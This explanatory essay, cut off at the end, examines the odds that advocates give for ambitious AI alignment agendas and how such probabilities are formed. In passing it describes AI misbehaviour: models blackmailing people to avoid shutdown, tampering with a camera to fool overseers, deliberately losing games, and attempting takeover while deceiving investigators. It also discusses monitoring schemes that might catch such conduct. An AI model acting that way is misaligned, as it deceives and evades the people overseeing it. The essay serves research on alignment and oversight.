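# How likely advocates of ambitious AI alignment research say it is to succeed

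## The research programmes and the numbers their advocates give

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Most of it deals with existing systems. Researchers find a bad behaviour, such as lying to users or cheating on tests, and train the model out of it. A smaller group of researchers wants a solution that would still hold for AI far more capable than any person, and they often concede that they may not find one. Some of them have estimated their chances, and the estimates differ widely. In December 2021 John Wentworth, in *The Plan*, gave his programme of basic theory a better than even chance of working in time. In August 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just returned to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave its most ambitious goals about a 10 percent chance.

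The two men gave their estimates nearly five years apart, for different research and with different ideas of what would count as success, and each was rating work he had chosen to do. So although Wentworth's number is at least five times as high, it doesn't show that his programme is five times as good a bet.

### What makes an agenda ambitious

A research agenda is a line of research with a stated goal and a rough plan for reaching it. The limits of ordinary alignment work help explain why someone would choose an agenda that may well fail. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that fairly simple additions to training reduced "agentic misalignment", such as a model blackmailing people to avoid being switched off, to essentially zero in the company's newer models. But Leike also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still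 read what the models write and judge whether it is any good. He expects many current methods to stop working as they do now once models act in ways that people can't follow, and he regards aligning such models as an unsolved problem.

People who work on ambitious agendas want methods that would hold up even when nobody can check the AI's work directly. Partial success may be worth little. For example, a lie detector that works only on models weaker than the people running it will fail when they need it. Wentworth compares this to trying to reach the moon by extending the range of gliders, which no reasonable amount of work would achieve. But he still expects partial progress on theory to be worth far more than extra effort on anything else, and he would switch to building something from the best understanding available if he had only 18 to 24 months left. "Ambitious" therefore describes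 an agenda's goal, and the value of partial success varies from one agenda to another.

### The five programmes

**Eliciting latent knowledge** is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out when people can't see it for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond by choosing actions that it predicts will lead the security camera to show the diamond in place. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera. The model must in some sense represent the tampering, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The obvious remedy, training the model to answer questions in cases that people can check, may not make it honest in other cases. Training could produce a model that reports what it has worked out or one that reports what a person would conclude from the footage, because both give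 the same answers in every case that people can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works "even in the worst case", so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible situation in which it failed. ARC now looks more broadly for explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does, hoping to use them to predict when it will misbehave.

**Agent foundations** is the theory of what agents are and how they reason and choose. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists decision theory, bounded rationality and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) among its topics. Wentworth asks whether a bacterium has goals, and what it would mean for one agent to be "trying to help" another whose picture of the world is completely different. He claims that researchers are still too confused about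 such questions to recognise whether an experiment has brought them closer to safe AI. He plans to clear up the confusion first and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. He also thinks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known organisation doing this work, long asked questions that were too narrow. For example, MIRI studied agents that copy themselves by asking what one proof system can prove about its successor. Wentworth would have started from a model of evolution and checked it against living things.

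**Provable safety** is the attempt to build AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The design has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. The proof holds only relative to the world model, so a system with a flawless proof can still be dangerous if the model leaves out some way the system can hurt people. Much of the difficulty therefore probably lies in describing the world and defining harm.

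**Ambitious interpretability** aims to fully understand how neural networks work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. As evidence of progress, he notes that in 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) to explain one simple behaviour, and still left other parts of the network unexplained. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller pieces, though only in models it trains from scratch to be easier to read. Every existing technique still scores zero on the field's strictest tests, and Gao grants that full understanding "might not even be possible".

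By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) its move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it can measure progress on practical tasks. One sceptic who replied to Gao argued that full human understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The sceptic added that if the advocates settled for good but incomplete explanations, it would be unclear how they differed from the pragmatists.

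**Automated alignment research** is the plan to have AI do alignment research. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, co-led by Leike, that would have a fifth of the computing power the company had secured and four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike now describes a more modest goal. He says researchers need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and the model can then work out how to align its more capable successors.

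Part of this programme already works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more serious limit here is that Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. They name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task where success is hard to judge. The ambitious version of the programme depends on whether AI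 agents can make progress on such tasks.

### Odds of success and odds of catastrophe

The *stated odds* of an agenda are the probability of success that an advocate (someone who leads it, works on it or raises money for it) gives in public. Not every advocate gives one. Leike, for example, writes that he has never been more optimistic about alignment but gives no probability. Such words are hard to convert into numbers. The discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013) centres on a well-known case. The physicist Enrico Fermi spoke of a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction, and by "remote" he meant ten percent. A colleague objected that if a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying of pneumonia, he would get excited about it.

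People in the field much more often state a *takeover estimate* or *extinction estimate*, which is the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. A researcher who gives a high estimate doesn't necessarily expect her own agenda to fail, because the estimate also depends on how likely she thinks catastrophe is if the agenda succeeds. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent. The first gives her agenda even odds but doubts that AI companies would use the results, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent if it succeeds and 90 percent if it fails. The second gives his agenda only a 10 percent chance but expects more from success, so he puts the chance of catastrophe at 35 percent if it succeeds and 85 percent if it fails. Both work out to 80 percent (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 and 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 85). Nor does a low estimate imply that a researcher expects the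 agenda to succeed. Christiano's own takeover estimate is around 20 to 30 percent, so in most of the futures that he expects to go well, ARC's agenda has not succeeded.

Whether to believe stated odds depends partly on the forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely their probabilities match what happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives things a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them comes true. A single outcome is little evidence of calibration. Fermi's 10 percent may have been a sensible reading of the evidence he had at the time, even though he went on to oversee the construction of the first nuclear reactor.

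When there are too few forecasts to check, the natural substitute is a *base rate*, or how often comparable efforts succeeded in the past. Someone taking the *outside view* forecasts from that record, while someone taking the *inside view* forecasts from the details of the project, such as which problems remain and how fast the work is going. The two views often disagree, and the outside view has its own problems. In the same discussion, one commenter cites fusion power, which has been "30 years in the future" since the middle of the twentieth century, as a warning against hopeful forecasts. Another repeats the reply from fusion's defenders that the early forecasts assumed funding that never arrived. If the defenders are right, the record is weaker evidence of how hard fusion is than it seems, so anyone who wants to use it as a base rate first has to settle whether they are.

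### Why the size of the number matters

A common defence of a long shot is that the payoff would be enormous. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows that this reasoning becomes absurd if pushed far enough. A mugger claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the man will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. "Pascal's mugging" now means being swayed by a tiny chance of a vast payoff, and a case for an agenda that rested on a one-in-a-billion chance of success would invite the charge. A chance of one in ten or one in fifty is an ordinary long shot. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, sets a deliberately cautious threshold of one in a million, because people routinely guard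 against risks that small and consider it prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots still practise for it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that people can reason tolerably about chances of one in 100 and even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion.

Meeting that threshold doesn't make an agenda a good choice. Lewis says that much lower odds make a project proportionally less promising, other things being equal, so a 2 percent chance is worth a fifth of a 10 percent chance at the same payoff. One participant in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post thought 10 percent was much too high to leave out of a major strategic calculation, but was still uncomfortable with building a life around it.

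A donor in that discussion raised a different worry, that giving $100 might still amount to being mugged because it changes the chance of success by only a minute amount. The reply was that it doesn't if the whole effort has a serious chance of success. Each extra dollar adds very little to the probability of success in any large project that either succeeds or fails, and the charge of mugging applies only when the entire route to a good outcome is wildly improbable.

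The size of the probability may not be all that matters, either. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, most people would pay the warlord and refuse the mugger. Kaczmarek argues that this is because snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits what we know about the world, while working magic would force us to reject much of that knowledge. The alignment agendas look like the snow by this test, because a full explanation of a neural network would surprise many researchers but wouldn't contradict known physics.

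Unlike weather forecasts, the odds given for alignment agendas don't rest on records of past outcomes. One commenter on Lewis's essay argues that tiny probabilities are suspect without such records, because a number that somebody has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The odds for alignment agendas could be wrong for the same reason, but the error matters less when the estimate is 10 percent. If an advocate's estimate is ten times too high, the chance is still one in a hundred. That error would matter a great deal to a funder choosing between agendas, but it wouldn't make the case for them a Pascal's mugging.

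## Working out what event a stated number refers to

An advocate who gives an agenda a 10 percent chance has some *success event* in mind, meaning a particular outcome with a deadline and conditions attached. Advocates rarely spell all of it out. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an agenda and still give odds that differ thirtyfold, because they are answering different questions. It makes sense to ask the following before comparing one number with another:

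- What counts as success? It could be a proved theorem, a tool that works on small networks, or a tool that works on the most capable models in use. The theorem is usually much the likeliest of these.
- By when? "Eventually" and "before broadly superhuman AI" can be decades apart.
- With what resources and cooperation? Some odds assume far more money than the agenda has, or access to the inside of a company's best model.
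- Does the number include use by AI developers? A safety tool that no company adopts leaves the risk roughly where it was.
- Is it a chance of success or a reduction in risk? If it's a reduction, is it a share of the risk or a number of percentage points?

Success is hard to define, even for people who try to write a definition down. *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* is a prediction-market question about the Alignment Research Center's work on explanations that are looser than proofs. A broadly applicable technique for eliciting latent knowledge would count as a yes, as would a public statement by Christiano that the research had substantially advanced alignment. The answer could also be yes if the agenda failed but work done along the way led to a similar advance. Mathematical success wouldn't be enough by itself. Someone who gave this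 question 30 percent wouldn't be disagreeing with an advocate who gave full success 10 percent, because the two estimates refer to different events.

Readers can easily confuse the chance of success with the reduction in risk, even when an advocate is careful. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 10 percent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He also estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. That is 2 percent of the risk, or 0.4 percentage points. A reader who took it to mean two percentage points would overstate the benefit fivefold.

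### An invented agenda

Suppose a researcher's agenda depends on a mathematical conjecture that she thinks is 60 percent likely to be true. If it's true, she sees a 30 percent chance that working tools will be ready before the deadline. If the tools are ready, she sees a 50 percent chance that AI developers will adopt them. She also sees a 25 percent chance that existing methods would otherwise have failed.

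| What someone asks her | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the central conjecture true? | 0.6 | 60% |
| Will the tools be ready in time? | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| Will developers use them? | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 9% |
| Will they prevent a failure that would otherwise have happened? | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 | about 2% |

She could honestly give any of the four answers if asked how likely her agenda was to work. If a funder heard her say 60 percent and heard a rival give 9 percent as the chance that developers would use his tools, the funder might give her the money even though their prospects were identical.

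Multiplying by 0.25 to get the 2 percent assumes, probably wrongly, that developers are equally likely to adopt the tools whether or not their existing methods are failing. They would presumably be more likely to adopt them if the methods were failing. Suppose the chance of adoption is 80 percent if the methods are failing and 40 percent otherwise. The overall chance of adoption is still 50 percent, so her 9 percent doesn't change, but the chance of preventing a failure rises to 3.6 percent (0.18 × 0.25 × 0.8). This increase requires developers to be able to tell that their methods are failing, which may be hard if the model is deceiving them.

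Her *counterfactual effect*, the difference between the outcome with her work and without it, could be even smaller. If there's a 50% chance that another team would have built the same tools anyway, she should claim only about half of the benefit.

### How the deadline drives the result

The researcher's 30 percent for having tools ready in time depends heavily on when the deadline falls. Suppose that, if the conjecture is true, her team has a 7 percent chance of finishing in any given year. The chance of failing T years in a row is 0.93 multiplied by itself T times, so the chance of finishing within T years is

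P = 1 − (1 − 0.07)^T

This gives about 30 percent in 5 years and 66 percent in 15. With 15 years, her estimate of the chance of having tools ready rises from 18 percent to 40 percent, although her opinion of the research hasn't changed. Researchers who disagree only about when superhuman AI will arrive can sound as if they disagree about the mathematics. A yearly chance and a date are more informative than a single figure that combines them.

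Few people are sure of the deadline, and using an average deadline in the formula gives too high an answer. A deadline equally likely to come after 1 year or after 19 years is 10 years away on average. The formula gives 52 percent for 10 years, but the average of its results for 1 year and 19 years is 41 percent, because shortening the deadline from 10 years to 1 lowers the chance of success more than extending it to 19 raises it.

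A constant yearly chance is also too simple, because failure is evidence that the problem is hard or that the conjecture is false. After five years without a result, the researcher's confidence in the conjecture should fall from 60 percent to about 51 percent. Small errors in the yearly figure also compound. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, parodies this kind of reasoning in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of the next century, because 99 percent feels reasonable for a distant year like 2093. That person ends up with a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone. If 99.9 percent had felt reasonable instead, the result would have been about 10 percent, and nobody knows enough about 2093 to choose between the two yearly figures.

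AI that does research mathematics changes both the yearly chance of success and the deadline. AI can now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, which should help any agenda that needs a mathematical result. ARC's researchers already rely on it heavily, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate the organisation's technical work as quickly as possible.

But AI also speeds up the building of more capable AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports results on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can improve a freely available model by training it further. Scores more than quadrupled in under a year, from 9.9 percent for a model from September 2025 to 23.2 percent for the best system in March 2026 and 44.7 percent for a system called Locus by August. With more computing power, Locus produced models that together beat the developers' own tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B.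 Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, so this is a long way from AI that builds its own successors.

The table shows how the two effects trade off, if AI help doubles the yearly chance from 7 to 14 percent.

| Years until the deadline | 7% a year | 14% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 53% |
| 10 | 52% | 78% |
| 15 | 66% | 90% |

If the deadline stays 15 years away, doubling the yearly chance of success raises the odds from 66 to 90 percent. If the same progress in AI also brings the deadline forward to 5 years, the odds fall to 53 percent, which is lower than the 66 percent for 15 years without AI's help. Doubling the pace of research roughly makes up for halving the time left.

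AI won't help all agendas equally. A computer can check a proof, but someone still has to decide which theorem would make AI safer. Christiano thinks that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. In the invented agenda, AI might settle the conjecture within months, but building the tools and getting them adopted might still take almost as long as before.

The date of an estimate matters for the same reason. Wentworth gave his better-than-even odds in December 2021, before AI could do this kind of mathematics, so neither his yearly chance nor his deadline is likely to be right today. Christiano wrote in August 2026 and discussed AI assistance at length, so his 10 percent presumably allows for it.

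### How people arrive at their numbers

The invented researcher multiplied the chances of a series of steps, a method called *decomposition*. This method suits agendas that depend on several claims all being true. Christiano describes ARC's plan as depending on two bets, and David Dalrymple, a leading advocate of provable safety, has set out the hypotheses his plan depends on.

When any one of several routes would be enough, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure instead. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Harms is answering, gives a 70 percent chance that ordinary training will make advanced AI safe enough without special effort. If it doesn't, he gives a 70 percent chance that more sophisticated methods will. The chance that both fail is 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so he is in effect 91 percent confident that alignment will succeed.

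*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a long list of routes can inflate an estimate. Ten routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds if they fail independently, but often they don't. Christiano thinks current attempts to shape how models generalise from their training are "very correlated", because capable models might learn to game their training however researchers arrange it. If they did, those attempts would all fail together.

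Other estimates rest on analogy. Christiano draws some optimism from the history of mathematics, in which people have explained the surprising patterns they found. Analogies can also count against a forecast. Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the risk from AI while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had a general sense that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong. The hard part is choosing the comparison, as it was with fusion power.

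All of these methods involve gut feeling, since somebody has to choose the probability of each step. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that experts asked about an AI catastrophe often have to give their best guesses because there is so little evidence. He recommends ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a probability.

An average can conceal very different possibilities, which is one reason to want more than a single number. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose an agenda has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of working. The average chance of overall success is about 6.5 percent, but in three cases out of four the chance is 0.5 percent or less, and in the fourth it is 25 percent. The 6.5 percent is still the right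 figure for a single all-or-nothing bet. But a funder who can stop early should care about the spread, because an inexpensive first year of research might show which case is true.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

If a plan has seven steps and each has a 70 percent chance of success, the plan has an 8 percent chance overall. Almost any plan can be divided into seven steps, and 70 percent sounds generous for each, so multiplying the steps' chances can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, which comes to about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination. When Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25 percent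 chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 74 percent.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. They forget that each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and even those who remember don't adjust enough. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. People also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so every extra step lowers the final estimate.

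How much this matters for the seven steps depends on what each 70 percent means. If each is the chance of success given that the previous steps succeeded, 8 percent is correct. If each is the chance of that step considered alone, the overall chance could be as high as 70 percent, if the steps always succeeded or failed together. If two of the seven steps turn out to be avoidable, the 8 percent becomes 17 percent.

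Yudkowsky used Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps. He had left out the alternative routes because they seemed much less likely, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter defended part of the criticism, pointing out that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3 percent chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, it would probably be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later steps more likely too. The same could be true of an alignment agenda. If the tools are ready on time, the field has probably gained money and talent, and developers may be more willing to listen.

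The opposite error is to leave out steps. The hypothetical researcher would do this if she gave her 18 percent as the chance of making AI safer, because that figure doesn't include the chance that the tools are adopted. If the tools also had to keep working on much larger models, and she gave that a 70 percent chance, her 9 percent estimate for adopted tools would fall to about 6 percent.

Some forecasters support breaking events down. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters did it all the time. Another forecaster, in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, said that people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen, and that going through the intermediate steps corrects this. The longest chain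 he remembered using had about four steps.

These are recollections, and Yudkowsky's case against the method rests on a couple of examples, so neither side has shown which error is more common. Advocates estimating their own agenda's chances seem more likely to forget steps than to list too many, because success depends on developers and timing as well as on the research they know best. A sceptic's long list may have too many steps, since Yudkowsky notes that people who want a low number are tempted to add more.

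### The dispute over Carlsmith's estimate

The best-documented argument about splitting an estimate into premises concerns the risk of AI takeover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the risk by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 percent. Nate Soares of MIRI thought this far too low and gave his own numbers for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Later, the company Good Judgment put the premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and Carlsmith (2023) published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

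| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
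| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 69% | about 0.2% |

Soares objected that anyone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith had also published a three-premise version, which again gave about 5 percent, and Soares remarked that 5 percent falls between those two values. He noticed the same effect in his own answers, which multiplied to 77 percent for the three-premise version, eight points higher than for the six-premise version. He took this as a sign that he hadn't adjusted his later probabilities enough.

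Soares also showed that the method can make safety look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and the research culture approaches alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. These weren't Soares's own numbers. He suspected that Carlsmith's risk estimate was low largely because he multiplied the conditions for catastrophe instead of the conditions for survival.

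Carlsmith replied that this calculation works only if survival requires all three conditions, and that it probably doesn't. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. More generally, he argued that some events do require many things to go right or wrong, and are as unlikely as multiplying the probabilities suggests. The skill lies in dividing an argument into steps that show how many things the event requires. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for the case about AI, and doubted that scenarios outside his six premises made up more than half of the risk.

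Carlsmith had acknowledged most of the method's weaknesses in the original report. He warned that compressing an argument into fewer premises can hide how much has to happen, and that the product of his probabilities was a lower bound because catastrophe could come without all six premises being true. His totals ranged from about 1 percent with cautious inputs to about 40 percent with alarming ones, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. The 5 percent figure was therefore too imprecise to settle an argument over a few percentage points.

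Part of the dispute came from misreading which event the estimate referred to. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith's estimate for giving only an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Carlsmith's 80 percent was for *strong incentives* to build a system that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power over people would involve. He thought narrower or less strategic systems might do much of the same work. Even so, companies now compete to sell AI agents, which makes Soares's 100 percent look closer to the truth than Carlsmith's 80.

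The superforecasters also estimated the whole event directly, which allows a rough test of the method. Their direct estimate was 1 percent, five times the product of their six answers. Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians taken across different people, but it's in the direction Soares would predict. An advocate who has multiplied steps can run the same check by also estimating the final outcome directly. If the two numbers are far apart, at least one of them needs more thought.

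Other differences in the table come from what counts as the event. The superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith, who regards this as largely a question of ethics, gave 95 percent. Putting their 40 percent into his calculation lowers his total from about 5 percent to about 2 percent without changing any prediction about what AI will do. The date also matters. The superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that AI with general human-level abilities arrives by 2070.

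## Eliciting latent knowledge and the Alignment Research Center's 10 percent

Unlike Carlsmith, who published a probability for every premise, Christiano gives his 10 percent in a single sentence. But *Returning to ARC* and his replies to its readers contain enough other estimates to show roughly what he is assuming. Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and a visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical. ARC began by looking for a way to get honest answers out of a model. It now tries to predict what a model will do by analysing its internal workings, and the 10 percent refers to this newer goal.

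### From honest answers to explanations

In the example of the AI that guards a diamond, training can't distinguish a model that reports what it has worked out from one that reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Their reports differ only when the footage is misleading, for example because a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. But the photograph also fools the people who label the training data, and if the data includes any such cases with the wrong label, they train the model to repeat what people believe.

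More labels of the same kind don't solve this, so ARC looked for something to check besides the model's answers. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it, but after the theft it shows a diamond because of the photograph. If researchers could explain why the AI's plans usually lead to footage of a diamond, they could test whether that explanation also covers the latest plan, and raise the alarm if it doesn't. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it requires explanations of neural networks precise enough for a computer to check, which nobody had.

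ARC's research therefore moved towards explanations. The posts on LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page show the order. The report on eliciting latent knowledge appeared in December 2021, and the results of a prize contest for solutions followed in March 2022. By November 2022, ARC had a paper on estimating quantities by presuming that they are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. A 2023 interview covered mechanistic anomaly detection, and in 2024 ARC published work on estimating the chance of very rare outputs.

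In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Neyman says the change led to the fastest conceptual progress he had seen since he first worked there in 2022.

### Predicting a network without running it

Neyman and colleagues start from a simple safety scheme that relies on sampling, which means running a network on many inputs and counting what happens. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the model to stop producing them. But some failures are too rare to find this way. If one input in a billion triggers a failure, a million random tests have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it, and a popular model could receive a billion inputs within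 days. A model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity might pass every test.

Mike Winer, a physicist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the alternative in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in June 2026. ARC wants to use a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has seen it cause one. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this kind of estimate is generally possible. It holds that for any network design and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. ARC has no full definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

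Winer illustrates the rule with a problem from number theory. Of the numbers from 1 to 2^30 (about a billion), what share have an even number of prime factors? Ten is 2 × 5, so it has two and counts as even. Twelve is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three and counts as odd. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers at random and finds 58 even and 42 odd. Scoring each even case as +1 and each odd case as −1 gives a total of 16, and there are two ways to estimate the average score S over all the numbers:

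- Sampling: S = 16 / 100 = 0.16, so the share of even cases is 58 percent.
- Mechanistic: S = 16 / 2^30 = 0.000000015, so the share is 50.0000007 percent.

The sampling estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate instead assumes that even and odd cases are equally common and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 100 known scores then determine 100 terms of the sum, and the expected value of all the others remains zero. The mechanistic estimate is far better in this case because the true share is extremely close to 50 percent. Sampling would require about 25 million numbers to reduce the typical error to a hundredth of a percentage point.

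The mechanistic estimate could also have been badly wrong. When Winer wrote, mathematicians had proved the first of its two assumptions but not the second. ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails, it fails for a reason, and that adding that reason to the estimator as "advice" would correct the estimate.

ARC already has estimators that work on some neural networks. Winer's favourite example takes the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, and calculates how the statistics of random inputs change from layer to layer. This estimates the network's average output with less computation than sampling. But the result is for networks with random weights. Training makes weights far from random, so the estimator could be badly wrong about a trained network until it has advice about what training put in the weights.

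For a trained network, that advice is the explanation ARC is looking for. Christiano hopes that a network with a trillion parameters (weights) will have an explanation of roughly the same size, which a computer would learn while the network trains and no person could read. One of his readers asked what use it would be for a chess program. Christiano answered that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. If the program sometimes lost on purpose, the explanation would not contain a description of this in words, but the predicted chance of winning would fall in those games.

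Researchers could look for a takeover attempt in a similar way, by asking for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. This would miss a model that could also fool the investigators, just as the photograph fools the people watching the camera. Christiano would then ask what a big investigation would find after people had shut down all the AI, but he calls even this "far from bulletproof".

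### The two bets

Christiano's first bet, based on experience in mathematics and physics, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. For example, someone who simulates balls on a pool table might expect them to spread out evenly but find that they gather on one side. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the surprise well enough for their calculations to match the result. Neural networks are the obvious exception. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem by running it, but nobody can calculate the rate from its weights. ARC hypothesizes that such a model is only larger and more complicated than other things people have explained, and Christiano thinks this is "very likely to be true". The record may somewhat overstate the evidence for this hypothesis, since mathematicians are more likely to remember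 the patterns they managed to explain.

The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discovered thousands of patterns by hand and could reliably explain them the same way. Training now finds far more complicated behaviour automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

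One reader thought ARC's bet sounded like a bet that P = NP, which means roughly that any problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think this is false. The reply was that the bet might well fail but has little to do with P = NP. This seems right, because the bet is about how much computation it takes to explain a network compared with training it, and doesn't require every hard search to become easy.

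Cryptography poses a more direct problem. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except its outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. To get around this, ARC proposes to watch the network throughout training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. That would presumably require access to the training run, and therefore help from whichever company is training the model.

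The two bets also show how much of the 10 percent depends on ARC's own progress. If "less than even" means 40 percent, Christiano would have to give ARC about a one in four chance of fully solving the problem in time, given that it is tractable, to arrive at 10 percent (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1). There's no need to multiply by the first bet as well, because an explanation must exist for people to find it. Both the 40 and the 25 are illustrations, but Christiano would probably give a figure several times higher than 10 percent if asked only whether ARC's central ideas were correct.

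### What would count as success

In a footnote, Christiano lists three conditions for the "most ambitious goals" to which he gives 10 percent:

1. ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
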